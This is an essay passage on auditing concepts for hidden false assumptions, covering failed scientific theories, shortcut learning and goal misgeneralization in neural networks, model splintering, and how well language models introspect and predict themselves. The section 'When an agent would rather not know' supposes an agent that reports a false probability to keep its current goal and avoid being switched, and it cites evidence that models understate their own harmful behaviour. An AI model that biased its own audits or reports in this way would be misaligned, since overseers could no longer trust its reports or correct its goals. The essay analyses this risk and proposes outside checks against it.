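Philosophers chose the theories on Laudan's list because they had failed. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi instead searched three reference works for entries that mention theories, entities or posits, and drew 40 at random from the 1,046 results. By his count, scientists still accept 32, have abandoned three (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and are still debating five.

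Mizrahi is right that we can't estimate a failure rate from a list of famous failures, but his own sample favours successes. Modern dictionaries of physics and chemistry mostly describe what scientists now believe, so most of their entries will be things that scientists haven't abandoned. He also searched articles published since the early 1980s for the word "posit" and, unsurprisingly, found many things that scientists still accept. A fairer test would take random entries from an encyclopaedia of 1890 and check how many are still in use.

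Even that test would miss many failed presuppositions. "Simultaneous" would count as a success because physicists still use the word, although they have given up an assumption everyone once made about it. So even if few concepts disappear, many of the surviving ones may contain mistakes nobody has noticed.

### Using AI to find more rivals

If people think of too few alternative theories, machines may be able to suggest more. Spelda and Stritecky, in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?*, propose using machine learning to explore the range of possible theories. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI systems can generate and compare candidate theories on a scale that people can't match, including whole families of gravity theories. An auditor could ask a system for theories that fit the evidence, then list what each one contradicts.

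Theorizer, a system described in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026), has already generated 2,856 theories from 13,744 scientific papers. A system that relies on existing papers could still be useful, because the material used to train AI systems includes many ideas that scientists abandoned or forgot, as *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) points out. A literature search in 1900, for example, could have found Poincaré's essay.

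But the lists may have gaps. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on puzzles with many correct answers, all known to the researchers. One type showed the model which parts of a network respond when each part is disturbed, and the model had to propose diagrams of what causes what. The models often gave valid answers, but as the number of valid answers grew, they repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the total.

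Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple formula. If a model has a probability $p$ of suggesting a particular hypothesis on each independent attempt, the chance that it never does so in $N$ attempts is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, 100 attempts will miss the hypothesis about 90% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding it. If $p$ is zero, more attempts don't help. The researchers also fixed the form of the answers in advance, so even a complete list would contain only the kinds of hypothesis they had thought of.

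*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests a harder test, giving an AI system all the scientific data available up to 1905 and seeing whether it discovers special relativity. In a related project, described in Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a developer trained a language model on text from before 1900, then trained it further to reason about observations that contradict the physics of that time, such as the photoelectric effect. This version scored 0.58 on a physics test, and a later one did better. The task is easier than an auditor's because the model receives the contradictory observation and only has to work out what is wrong.

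Opinions differ on what such systems can discover. In January, Zahavy (2026) argued in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations. In August, *Quo Vadis?* (2026) found that AI had not yet made discoveries comparable to the most transformative in science, but cited research suggesting that AI systems can develop abstract concepts that people don't immediately understand. Such a system might detect an assumption before any person could state it, and the auditor would then need the system to explain what it had found.

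### What a clean audit means

If an auditor checks every assumption behind a concept that anyone can think of and finds nothing wrong, this shows only that none of those assumptions is known to be false. One of them may still turn out to be false, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. An audit of "simultaneous" in 1890 would have found nothing wrong, although the concept presupposed that all observers agree on which events happen at the same time, which special relativity later denied.

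A hidden mistake need not make a concept collapse, and the one about simultaneity didn't. But anyone whose goal depended on the failed inference would have had no warning, and the clean result might have made them overconfident.

### Estimating exposure

An auditor could estimate a concept's exposure, meaning the risk that it rests on a false assumption nobody has noticed, without knowing what that assumption is. Similarly, an insurer can charge more for an old house without knowing which pipe will burst.

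We can look at how far people use the concept beyond the conditions in which they have tested it. Fahrbach distinguishes between expecting a theory to keep making correct predictions of a familiar kind and expecting it to also make correct predictions of a new kind. The second is much riskier than the first, which needs only ordinary induction from past cases and which he thinks even Stanford could largely accept.

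An auditor in 1890 could have noticed that people were applying simultaneity far outside the conditions in which they had tested it. The people who had compared clocks were all on earth and hardly moving relative to one another. When astronomers said that something was happening "now" on a distant star, they were applying the concept over distances about ten trillion times longer than a 1,000 km telegraph line. That was a warning sign, even though nobody could have said what might go wrong. Temperature is similar, because the rule that a lower number means a colder object failed only when physicists produced a kind of system that nobody had measured before.

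There are other signs to look for:

- **Remoteness:** Novick and Scholl, following Stanford, say the risk of missing an alternative is greater for things that are further from what we can perceive. A quark is more remote than an amoeba.
- **Time and effort:** Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the chance of a theory having unknown rivals depends on how long ago it was proposed and how the scientific community is organised. If many people have had good reasons to look for a rival and have found none, that is some evidence that there isn't one.
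- **New assumptions still turning up:** Suppose the auditor collects 200 suggested assumptions from different people, and ten of these were suggested only once. By a method that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, the chance that the next suggestion will be new is about 10 in 200, or 5%. This doesn't count assumptions that none of these people could ever think of.

These signs can only give a rough ranking. Some concepts work far beyond the conditions in which people first tested them. Chemists worked out the periodic table on earth, for example, but it also applies to the elements in distant stars. The auditor also has to decide which conditions matter, and could overlook the important one. In 1890, an auditor would more naturally have asked how far apart the clocks were than how fast the observers were moving. It helps to record everything the past tests had in common, even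 features with no obvious relevance.

The estimate should be for a particular goal, because two goals can use the same concept in very different conditions. Relativity makes almost no difference to a railway company that wants two trains to leave at the same time. But suppose two colonies around distant stars sign a treaty to punish whichever fires first. If each fires before news of the other's shot could have reached it, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about who fired first, and all of them can be right.

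## Bundled correlations in concepts learned by machines

Before Einstein, people had no reason to decide whether "simultaneous" meant simultaneous for one observer or for everyone, because as far as they knew the two always went together. A neural network is in a similar position when two features always occur together in its training data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, imagine training a network on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The network could label every photograph correctly by looking at the animal, the ground or both, and the data doesn't show which of these the labellers had in mind. Its concept of a cow may then be a correlational bundle, which treats several features that occurred together in training as one.

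### Why a few exceptions may not help

Suppose we train a network on 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds. In 95% of them the background matches the bird, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A classifier that uses only the background would therefore be right 95% of the time on these photographs. One that uses only the bird would be right 90% of the time, because some birds are small or partly hidden.

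| | All 1,000 photographs | The 950 that match | The 50 that don't match | New photographs with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Bird only | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If training rewards average accuracy, it favours the classifier that ignores the bird. Combining the two clues doesn't help either, if each gives only a yes-or-no answer and they go wrong independently. When they disagree, there are two possibilities:

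- The background is right and the bird is hard to make out. This happens in $0.95 \times 0.10 = 9.5\%$ of photographs.
- The bird is clear and the background is misleading. This happens in $0.05 \times 0.90 = 4.5\%$ of photographs.

The best policy is therefore to classify every photograph by its background. Classifying by the bird would be more accurate only if the network could recognise birds correctly more than 95% of the time. Relying on the background is sound for photographs like those in the training set, but it will fail where birds and backgrounds no longer match.

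The same thing can happen in medicine. Lee and colleagues describe a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung had a thin tube in their chest to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the tube, and it then does worse on untreated patients.

Researchers can also create a bundle by accident when they combine datasets. Suppose one laboratory films a robot picking up cups, with the camera always on the left, and another films a robot opening drawers, with the camera always on the right. Neither dataset contains a correlation, because its task and camera angle never change, but in the combined dataset the camera angle predicts the task perfectly. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) proves that this kind of correlation can be stronger when each dataset has less variety, and that it weakens as the datasets overlap more.

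### Waterbirds and CoinRun

Researchers usually call this problem shortcut learning, a name Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularized in 2020. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced a standard benchmark for it, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of each type of bird in the training set has the matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way labelled 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% for the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

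CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent has to avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. It could still play the game well, but it was pursuing the wrong goal.

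Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that such an agent picked up the coin in 59.1% of levels. This was only slightly better than the 55.5% scored by a simple program that always moved right, because the coin is often in the way.

A little variety in training can teach an agent to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better if just 2% of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped heading for the corner.

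More recent systems also rely on shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, including GPT-4o and o3. The questions involved 124 kinds of misleading feature, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene. The best model scored 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

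The scores are low partly because Yang and colleagues started with questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. On new images with the same misleading features, o3 scored 50.0%. All 15 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these figures don't show how current models would do.

The older benchmarks aren't solved under all conditions either. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested methods using very few images from the new conditions and no labels for them. Most existing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training. A new method raised accuracy by 38.9 points on Waterbirds but only 6.6 points on a set of coloured digits.

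### Orbits and the law of gravity

With birds, we can say which feature the network should have used. It is harder to say what a network has learned when the features are scientific quantities. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a gravitational force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did had also learned Newton's mechanics. The study had three stages:

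1. **Predicting orbits:** They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.
2. **Learning small new tasks:** They trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets, in which the right answer depended only on the quantities that matter in Newton's mechanics, such as relative positions and velocities. A network that had learned to organise orbits by these quantities should give similar answers for orbits in similar states. Instead, it often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.
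3. **Predicting forces:** They trained the network to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems.

The program found five different formulas, but none was Newton's law, and three didn't include the distance between the planet and the sun. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time. They conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules that don't carry over to new tasks.

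We shouldn't assume that the network contained five laws of gravity, because a search for a formula will return one even if the predictions follow no simple rule. But the second stage doesn't depend on that search, and it also suggests that the network wasn't using Newton's quantities.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, then trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Predicting legal moves had not required the network to distinguish between such boards.

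*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 symbols, so at first the network treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added some noise during training. They then varied how many past positions the network could see and measured how accurately they could read different quantities from its internal activity, with 1 as a perfect score.

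| Positions the network could see | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network computed something very close to Newton's force when it was given two positions, but when it was given a hundred, it fitted an ellipse to the past orbit and continued it. The data were the same in both cases.

Neither study could have shown which was right, because the simulated planets didn't pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Real planets do, so their orbits aren't exact ellipses, but we can still predict them by adding up the forces. Liu and colleagues suspect that only a network that uses forces would work in very different situations, though they didn't test this. On the simulated orbits, the network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately because it was less sensitive to noise. As with the birds,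 training for accuracy alone could favour the feature that would fail later.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where features that used to agree no longer do. Armstrong and colleagues define it as a change in conditions that makes once-valid definitions and concepts stop working. One of Armstrong's examples is honour. At various times, people treated personal integrity, reputation, high rank and chastity as parts of one clear thing, but they now regard these as separate. Someone who wants to "act with honour" therefore has to decide which to pursue.

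A goal has splintered if two or more reasonable versions of it give the same results in all the old cases but differ in new ones. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "reach the end" gave the same score on every training level, but their scores differ once the coin is moved.

A learned goal can even count a feature backwards without anyone noticing. Suppose a robot sorts smooth, dark, red cubes from furry, glowing, blue eggs, and scores each object by

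$$\text{cube} + \tfrac12\,\text{smooth} + \tfrac12\,\text{dark} - \text{red},$$

where each feature counts as 1 if the object has it and 0 if it doesn't. Every red cube in training scores 1 and every blue egg scores 0, so the robot sorts them perfectly. But a red egg that is furry and glows would score −1, lower than a blue one, even if its makers had wanted it to collect red things.

New details don't always split a concept into conflicting versions. If the robot learns that some of its cubes are reddish purple, all the reasonable versions of its goal may still give the same result for every object it meets.

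Features that occurred together in training can also stop occurring together without any change in the agent's ontology. If we train a classifier on black cats and white dogs and then show it a white cat, it may label the cat a dog, but it still represents the world in the same terms. In an ontological crisis, the agent's model of the world changes. Designers can watch for unfamiliar cases like the white cat, but for an ontological crisis they need to check how the agent updates its model.

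### How good the analogy with presupposition is

Concepts that carry a presupposition and concepts that bundle correlated properties both depend on certain things going together. We could even call caloric a bundle of energy and entropy, since people had no reason to separate the two and treated them as one.

A bundle of correlations doesn't assert anything. The CoinRun agent has no beliefs about where coins belong, and it may not even distinguish the coin from the wall behind it. So we can't ask which assumptions it would give up, the way we could ask a churchgoer about their assumptions about souls. Its concept is closer to what Stich and Ravenscroft call a recipe, which can work badly but can't be false.

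The criterion seems to predict that a bundle will survive if it contains no false theory and only tracks a regularity. Yet the regularity in CoinRun ended when someone moved the coin. A defender could reasonably reply that the criterion only covers robust regularities, and this one wasn't robust. But then someone has to judge, before a regularity fails, how robust it is, and knowing that the concept contains no theory doesn't help with that.

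Bundles also tend to fail gradually. In the bird example, the background classifier's accuracy equals the proportion of photographs in which the background matches, so if that proportion falls from 95% to 70%, its accuracy does too. By contrast, if there are no souls, no one has ever saved one. The difference isn't always this sharp, since only some uses of the concept of caloric survived.

The most useful difference is that we can often test a bundle by separating its features. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in its way. Nobody could have predicted this from its behaviour in training, because colour and shape had always gone together.

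The test doesn't show that the agent was wrong, since "yellow" and "line" fitted its training equally well. Its training left the question open, as people's earlier use of "straight" did in David Papineau's example. The agent's designers can say which feature they meant, if they ever thought about it. They also have to think of separating the features, which nobody did with simultaneity.

### Changing one feature at a time

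Yang and colleagues used this kind of test to find out which of GPT-4o's errors were due to shortcuts. Of 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, it attributed 1,717 errors to a misleading feature, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, Yang and colleagues generated ten new images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept a case only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points higher on the images without the feature.

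GPT-4o and a person had both blamed a shortcut for all 194 cases, but only 124 passed, so a plausible explanation is not enough to confirm a shortcut. The confirmed cases make up about 1% of the original errors, but the true share is probably higher because each case had to pass several strict filters.

Warning the models about misleading features helped somewhat, raising GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still close to guessing. Training on images with misleading features worked better. One small model's score rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on kinds of misleading feature that were not in its training, but its overall performance fell by 14%. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the models' ordinary success comes from shortcuts, which makes sense because an umbrella usually is a sign of rain.

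### Scoring the worst group

If we already suspect two features, we can divide the examples into groups and look at the lowest score as well as the average. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Sagawa and colleagues also used the groups in training. Ordinary training minimises the average error, whereas theirs, called group DRO, minimises the error in whichever group is doing worst:

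$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \text{error}_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's settings and $g$ for a group.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Stopping early matters because a large network can memorise its training images. The ordinary network eventually labelled all of them correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so checking only the training images would have revealed no problem. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training early, the network had memorised less, and it got almost every image in the worst group wrong.

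This method can only protect groups that somebody has defined. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within one of the rare groups in Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most methods dropped noticeably. The dataset also mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds. A network that classifies one of them as a landbird is therefore marked wrong, so some of the errors that researchers attribute to shortcuts may be correct classifications.

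### Training models to disagree

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows that when nobody knows which features to suspect, asking a person about the cases where the network has low confidence can fail to expose a shortcut. A network that has learned a shortcut is often very confident even when features that usually occur together don't, because the shortcut still gives a clear answer. For example, a network that classifies images by their background may confidently misclassify a duck in a forest.

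Several networks that use different features will disagree about the duck, even if each is confident. Lee and colleagues use this in a method called DivDis:

1. Give a network two or more output layers, called heads, and train each head to label the training images correctly.
2. Show the heads unlabelled images from the new conditions, and adjust them so that their answers are as independent as possible.
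3. Ask a person to label a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that does best.

It wouldn't work to reward the heads simply for giving opposite answers. One head could then copy the other and reverse its answer on every new image, and both would still rely on the same feature. Lee and colleagues therefore minimise the mutual information between the heads, which measures how much one head's answer $a$ tells us about the other's answer $b$:

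$$I = \sum_{a,\,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The mutual information between two heads is zero when their answers are independent. It is high when one head always reverses the other, so the method penalises such a head.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a harder version of Waterbirds, in which every training image had a matching background. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately. Networks trained separately tend to learn the same easy feature, so they don't vary enough. With four labels, DivDis also did better than two other methods did with 128.

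DivDis was less successful on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. On the standard version, it scored 55.0% on the worst group, while an earlier method scored 81.1% when tuned with group labels and only 40.6% without them. DivDis also needs unlabelled images in which the features already appear separately, so it can't give much warning before that happens.

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun. Their agent looked at 50 new levels without receiving any rewards and produced two guesses about its goal, which amounted to reaching the end and getting the coin. After a person chose between them, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that pursued both goals without asking got it in 65.4%, and the ordinary agent in 59.1%. The method is proprietary, so the result is hard for others to check, but it illustrates how an agent could respond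 when its goal splinters, either by asking a person or by looking for an action that does well on every reasonable version of the goal.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for the features in a network's internal activity. Liu and colleagues did this with linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity, such as force, from the activity. But a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. A probe for force scored about 0.9 even in the network that fitted ellipses, so someone who had looked only for force might have concluded that the network had learned Newton's mechanics. Vafa and colleagues make the same objection to probes, so they tested how their network learned new tasks instead. Liu and colleagues add that a researcher has to know what to look for before using a probe.

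For images, researchers can highlight the regions that most affect an answer. Lee and colleagues did this with images that each paired a handwritten digit with a car or truck. Two heads gave the same answer, but one responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. A person who knew that the answer should depend on the vehicle could choose the right head from a single training image.

Once researchers have found a bundle, they can try to make the network rely less on the unwanted feature. Deep Feature Reweighting (2022) keeps the features a network has learned and retrains only its last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it needed far fewer of these examples than ordinary training with them added, but more than DivDis. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) proposes using broader categories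 to separate the features when nobody has labelled the groups and some combinations never appear in training. For waterbirds and landbirds, the broader category could be "bird", which applies to the animal but not to the lake behind it.

None of these methods can determine which feature is unwanted. A doctor diagnosing new patients needs a classifier that ignores the tube in the X-ray, but when a hospital searches its records for past cases of collapsed lung, the tube is good evidence.

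## Whether an agent can audit its own goal concepts

The hospital can decide whether the tube in an X-ray is good evidence by asking what the classifier is for. Other goals are harder to check, and an agent may have to do some of the checking itself, because it will meet cases its designers never see. Suppose the hospital also uses an AI system to schedule operations, and one of the system's goals is that no operation goes ahead without the patient's consent.

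### An audit of "the patient's consent"

An audit of this goal would have five steps:

1. State the commitments. People who talk about consent assume that the patient understands the operation, that nobody has pressured them, that they have said yes or signed a form, and that their answer reports a preference they already had. This is the same kind of list that Lewis turns into a Ramsey sentence.
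2. Mark the ones that people would not give up. If a patient signs a form in a language she can't read, doctors will say she didn't consent, so understanding is a core commitment. If a patient who can't write nods instead, they will say he did, so the signature isn't. They may never have considered whether the preference has to exist beforehand.
3. Test each one against present knowledge. Staff can check a patient's understanding by asking them to explain the operation. The assumption about preferences is more doubtful, because people are more willing to have surgery when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die.
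4. Look for cases where the features come apart. In most hospital records, a signature goes with understanding, so a system that learned from them may have bundled the two. The auditor could try a patient who signed after taking a sedative, and one who understands and agrees but hasn't signed.
5. Record what the goal should become if a commitment proves false. If a patient's preference depends on the wording, the goal could become "the patient gives the same answer to both descriptions, or a doctor talks it through with them first".

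The hospital doesn't have to abandon consent because of the finding about preferences. Consent also protects people from operations they have refused, and it can do this even if some people haven't made up their minds in advance.

### Whether models use the concepts they define

In the first step, the system has to say what it means by "consent", but a correct definition doesn't show that a model uses the concept correctly. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example, where guessing would give 50%, and 40% of the time when producing or editing an example.

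Newer models may do better, but they aren't fully consistent either. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, write something with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. The models averaged 0.89 for single examples and 0.60 for lists, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a clinical test, the more consistent models also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed. A system that always applies "consent" the same way may therefore be making the same mistake every time, and checking its answers against each other can't reveal this.

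In the second step, the auditor asks what would have to change before the system stopped calling something consent. Models are bad at this kind of question. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to make simple judgements, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns more than $50,000, and then to change the details so that their judgement would be reversed. The researchers had already collected each model's verdict on every combination of details, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

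When the models could make changes of any size, 97% of their changes to the income cases reversed the verdict, but most were much larger than necessary. When they had to make the smallest possible change, only 36% of their changes did. Across three datasets, the models found the smallest change 14.9% of the time. Showing the system a range of patients and recording its verdicts is therefore safer than asking it where consent ends.

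Models can also learn a rule without being able to state it. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* describes two small models that learned, without being told the rule, to look up two symbols in a table of numbers, subtract the smaller number from the larger, and find the result in a table of colours. When asked for the rule, they generally made up a wrong one. In a version that used addition, they often gave the right rule, but they had guessed it about as often before being trained on the task. An auditor who hears a correct account of a rule should therefore check whether a model not trained on the task would say the same.

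People have similar trouble. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment on classifying objects, in which participants described rules that were generally much less specific than the ones they seemed to be applying.

### Explaining and predicting decisions

Models do better at reporting how they weigh features in one kind of choice. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters, such as a Macbeth who is buying a flat. Each character had randomly assigned weights for five features, such as ceiling height, but the training examples showed only the choices. The weights the models then reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they were actually using, where 1 would be perfect. Before this training, the models' reports were almost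 unrelated to those weights, so common-sense guesses about the characters can't explain the result.

After training on correct reports for half of the characters, the models reached about 0.75 on the other half. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model learned to report such preferences accurately without training in self-report.

Psychologists have long doubted that people can audit their own goals. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and make up explanations afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found more accurate self-reports. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine ways, then said how much each feature had mattered. The average correlation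 between their answers and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films.

Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices and were paid for accuracy. But they were less accurate about how they had combined the features, such as whether they had weighed them all or relied on only one. Likewise, a doctor may know that understanding matters most to her but not notice that she relies on the signature when she is busy.

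The scheduling system also has to predict what it would do in cases it hasn't met. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what the models did on nine tests, including one that measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
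| Model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

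Asking the models about themselves worked no better than asking them about AI agents in general, so they seem to have been relying on a general idea of how AI systems behave. Larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at describing themselves.

Explanations of particular decisions are more useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to judge cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their verdicts. Other models then predicted each model's verdict on a similar case, with and without the explanation. The explanations cut prediction errors by 11% to 37%, and helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones.

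But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men when the alternative was to swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. But when the men and women changed places, it swerved and killed the men.

This suggests a way to run the fourth step. The auditor can ask the system to judge a particular patient and explain the verdict, then change a detail and see whether the explanation still fits. The changes should include details the system never mentions. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models that compared pieces of writing changed their verdicts depending on the author's stated age, but almost never gave age as a reason.

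It also matters whether the designers wrote the goal down. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (*The Quine Test*, 2026) had ten models describe themselves, then gave the descriptions to other models to see if they would make the same choices as the models described on 110 questions. On average, the descriptions didn't help. But when a model had a written policy telling it what to prefer, its self-description passed on those preferences almost as well as the policy did. A system can therefore probably restate a consent policy from its instructions, but we shouldn't rely on its description of one it learned in training.

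An audit may also change the goal it examines. After the models read their own descriptions, the similarity of their choices to their earlier ones fell from 0.979 to 0.918, where 1 means identical. Unrelated text had a slightly smaller effect on average. The auditor should therefore record the system's decisions before asking it to describe itself.

### Detecting a concept from the inside

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests more directly whether models can detect what is happening inside them. Lindsey added the activity pattern for a concept to a model's network and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice", which is mildly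 encouraging for a model's ability to audit a concept like "consent".

Others doubt that this is introspection in a strong sense. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that open models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably say what, and that they guessed common words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) used only the text of the prompt to push four models towards a concept, and the models often reported an injection even though there was none.

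Failure to report an injection doesn't always mean that a model can't detect it. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) raised a small model's success rate from 0.4% to 85% by training it on the task. In *Latent Introspection*, accurate information about how introspection works raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states.

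A model that can detect only that something is unusual could still stop and flag a difficult patient's case for help, but it couldn't identify for the auditor which assumption about consent had caused the difficulty.

### When an agent would rather not know

An agent may also have a reason to avoid an accurate audit. Suppose its only goal is to save souls, and its designers have told it to switch to relieving suffering if the probability that souls exist falls below 20%. The evidence puts that probability at 10%. The agent still values a 10% chance of saving a soul more than relieving suffering, which its present goal gives no value, so it serves that goal better by reporting 25%. It would have no such incentive if it were certain that souls don't exist. The incentive requires some remaining doubt, and that doubt also makes a biased report hard to detect.

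In the hospital example, the system's incentive to question signed forms depends on its goal. If the goal is for patients to understand and agree, the system benefits from learning that signed forms are poor evidence of this, but it gains nothing if its designers reward it for keeping the operating theatres full. A surgeon who has relied on signed forms for years may also be reluctant to accept that they are poor evidence.

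There is little direct evidence that AI systems bias audits to protect their goals. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general, by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training a model to sound well behaved could produce this gap without any motive to protect its goals. Whatever the cause, asking about AI agents in general removed most of the understatement, which is a good reason to ask that way.

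The hospital can also set the questions and the threshold before the audit, and have someone else judge the results. Given the same record of a model's past behaviour, an outside model predicted that model's later behaviour better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19). The agent's explanations are still useful evidence, given how much they helped the predictors, but the agent shouldn't decide whether its own goal has passed.

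### Who decides on the repair

If patients' answers depend on the wording, the hospital could accept the first answer, require the same answer to both descriptions, or use the description that patients later say they prefer. Yudkowsky's rule that by default we should value whatever a thing turns out to consist of doesn't settle the choice, because each option keeps something of what people meant by consent.

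The scheduling system could choose the repair itself, and it may know more about the cases than anyone else. But it would be judging the repairs with the concept that needs repair, and it may prefer the repair that disrupts its plans least. Babu and colleagues describe early work on how models use this kind of authority, in which Kirgis and Hua had models revise the documents that govern them and recorded whose authority and benefit were asserted in the changes. It is still an open question whether the revised documents would change the models' behaviour.

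The designers can test a repaired concept of consent before anyone relies on it, but they may choose a version that is easy to measure, such as a signed form. Patients have the strongest claim to say what consent is for, because it exists to protect them. But they will disagree with one another, and some may want to keep a false assumption, just as a churchgoer might insist that an agent keep trying to save souls.

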